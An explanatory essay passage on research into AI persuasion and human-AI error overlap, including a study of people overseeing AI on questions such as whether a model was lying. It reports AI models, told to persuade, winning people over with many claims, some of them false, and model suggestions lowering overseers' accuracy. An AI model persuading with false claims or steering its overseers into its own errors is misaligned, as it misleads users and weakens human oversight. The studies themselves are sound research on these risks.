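In the first three experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, either a person or an AI model, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic, and the effects are changes relative to that group.

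The human persuaders had strong reasons to try, because the best in most groups could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues selected one group through a tournament among 1,154 members of the public, keeping roughly the top tenth. Another group was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid research time. A third group came from a professional fundraising firm.

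| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The row comes from a slightly different analysis, in which the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters' own effect improved, but by little enough that it could be chance.

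The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can send. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds.

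These claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This suggests that readers may not notice when a predictor's explanation is wrong.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after the conversation. The canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

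Most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. But a decision made on the day of the conversation, such as signing a contract or emptying a bank account, would not wear off in the same way.

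The human persuaders in these experiments were volunteers from paid surveys who were talking to strangers by text, so an old friend or an experienced negotiator might do better against an AI than they did. The AI models also had instructions to persuade, which a predictor would normally lack, so the experiments don't show that models persuade people unprompted.

But the models were instructed to persuade by providing information, and a helpful explanation of a forecast also contains a lot of information. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Suppose the boiler repairer asks a model whether the price of brass will rise, and it replies with a forecast and 30 facts about copper mines and shipping costs. She knows little about mining, and checking all 30 claims would take her all afternoon. If the forecast is wrong, those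 facts could make her more confident in it than the forecast alone would have.

### Mistakes that both of them miss

The repairer could also use a model to check her own work. Suppose she misses 20% of the faults in the boilers she inspects, and a model that studies her photographs and readings misses 30%. If she acts on every correct warning, a fault gets through only when both of them miss it. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same faults. If a and b are the two rates and r is the correlation between their misses, then

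share that both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With no correlation, the second part is zero and 20% × 30% = 6% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 15% do. The correlation can't go above about 0.76 with these figures. At that point the model misses every fault she misses, so she catches no more faults with it than she would alone.

The model could even make things worse by changing how she works. If she became careless because she expected the model to catch her mistakes, she might miss 40% of faults instead of 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, about 23% of faults would then be missed by both, compared with the 20% she missed without the model.

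*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the simple multiplication to argue that people judge AI models too harshly. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test whose makers concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratory use, partly because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that what matters is how many hazards the person and the model both miss. If a researcher catches 80% and a model catches 70%, Radpour calculates that both miss only 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and catches half, both miss 15%.

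Radpour's paper reports no experiment, and its calculation assumes that the person's errors and the model's are independent. Radpour acknowledges that this assumption would fail if people deferred to the model uncritically, and calls that the most dangerous case. Radpour still expects the errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the model only advises or checks, because a model doesn't get tired or stop noticing a familiar danger. That is a good reason to expect some independence, but both the person and the model could miss a hazard that is rare or barely visible.

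The general argument is more robust than the figures. A mediocre model can be well worth having when the person is worse at spotting hazards. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the tired researcher and the model would together miss about 26% of hazards, roughly half as many as the researcher alone.

### Whether people correct a model's mistakes

Later in 2026, a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), measured how far people's errors overlap with those of AI models. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that people overseeing AI might have to answer, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question under each set of conditions, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

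People working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues put the correlation between human and model errors at about 0.4, which is fairly close to the 0.5 in the boiler example.

Combining people's answers with Sonnet's could still have improved accuracy a lot. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

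Shi and colleagues then tried two ways of using a model to help people. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and to 64.5% with the second.

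The models' suggestions changed people's accuracy more than these averages show. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people scored 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On those Gemini got wrong, they scored 36.2% without help and 21.8% with Gemini's. People did better with help on the questions the models got right, but a second opinion is least useful on those. The share of questions that both the person and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%.

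Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On one set of questions about lying, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. People who picked one of the suggestions in those cases chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though nobody had told them which was Sonnet's first choice. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason. The second method often left people with little to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller parts.

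The other hope was to find a rule for when to trust the person and when to trust the model. Shi and colleagues tried this across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help. Some combinations did better than the person or the model alone, and others did worse. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person alone and the model alone. Nobody seems to have found a reliable rule yet.

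The comparison between people with and without help is observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. Each method also used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. The models that helped people could not search the web, although the versions that Shi and colleagues compared people with could on two of the eight sets of questions. But with both methods, people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by around 15 points, the opposite of what Radpour's calculation requires.

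Both methods did help on a set of questions about bias, where they raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Shi and colleagues point to earlier research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. They also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice. The repairer could write down what she thinks is wrong with a boiler before she looks at the model's answer, which would take a minute and protect her from agreeing too quickly.

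### What a search engine already does

Search results can be performative as well. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, and their clicks help to keep it there. Someone who searches for news about a bank could also find a rumour, believe it and withdraw their savings. But the panic in the bank example starts because everybody sees one figure from a source they trust, and ten articles that disagree don't give every saver the same figure to act on.

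A better predictor is therefore more likely to change what it predicts. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, so savers have good reason to take their forecasts seriously. If an excellent predictor wrongly forecast the bank's failure even once, it might cause that failure, whereas one with a poor record could forecast it every week without doing much harm.

The search-ranking experiments show that a search company can persuade people too, by choosing which pages they see first. Those experiments measured different things from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, so we can't say which effect is larger, but the methods clearly differ. A search engine can only reorder what other people have written, and a reader with doubts must type another query and read more pages. A language model can answer each doubt as it comes up, in words written for that reader. It can also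 do this for a million people at once, which no team of canvassers could.

People who use search engines miss mistakes for some of the same reasons, as when the repairer trusts a page that gives the wrong wiring. But a list of results leaves the verdict to her, and the pages may contradict one another, which gives her a reason to look more closely. A predictor has usually weighed the evidence before she sees it, so if it makes a mistake, she may see one confident answer instead of the disagreement that would have warned her.

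Asking a second model is a weak precaution if both models make the same mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and those of people working without help. The repairer would probably learn more by calling a colleague who hadn't already asked a model the same question.
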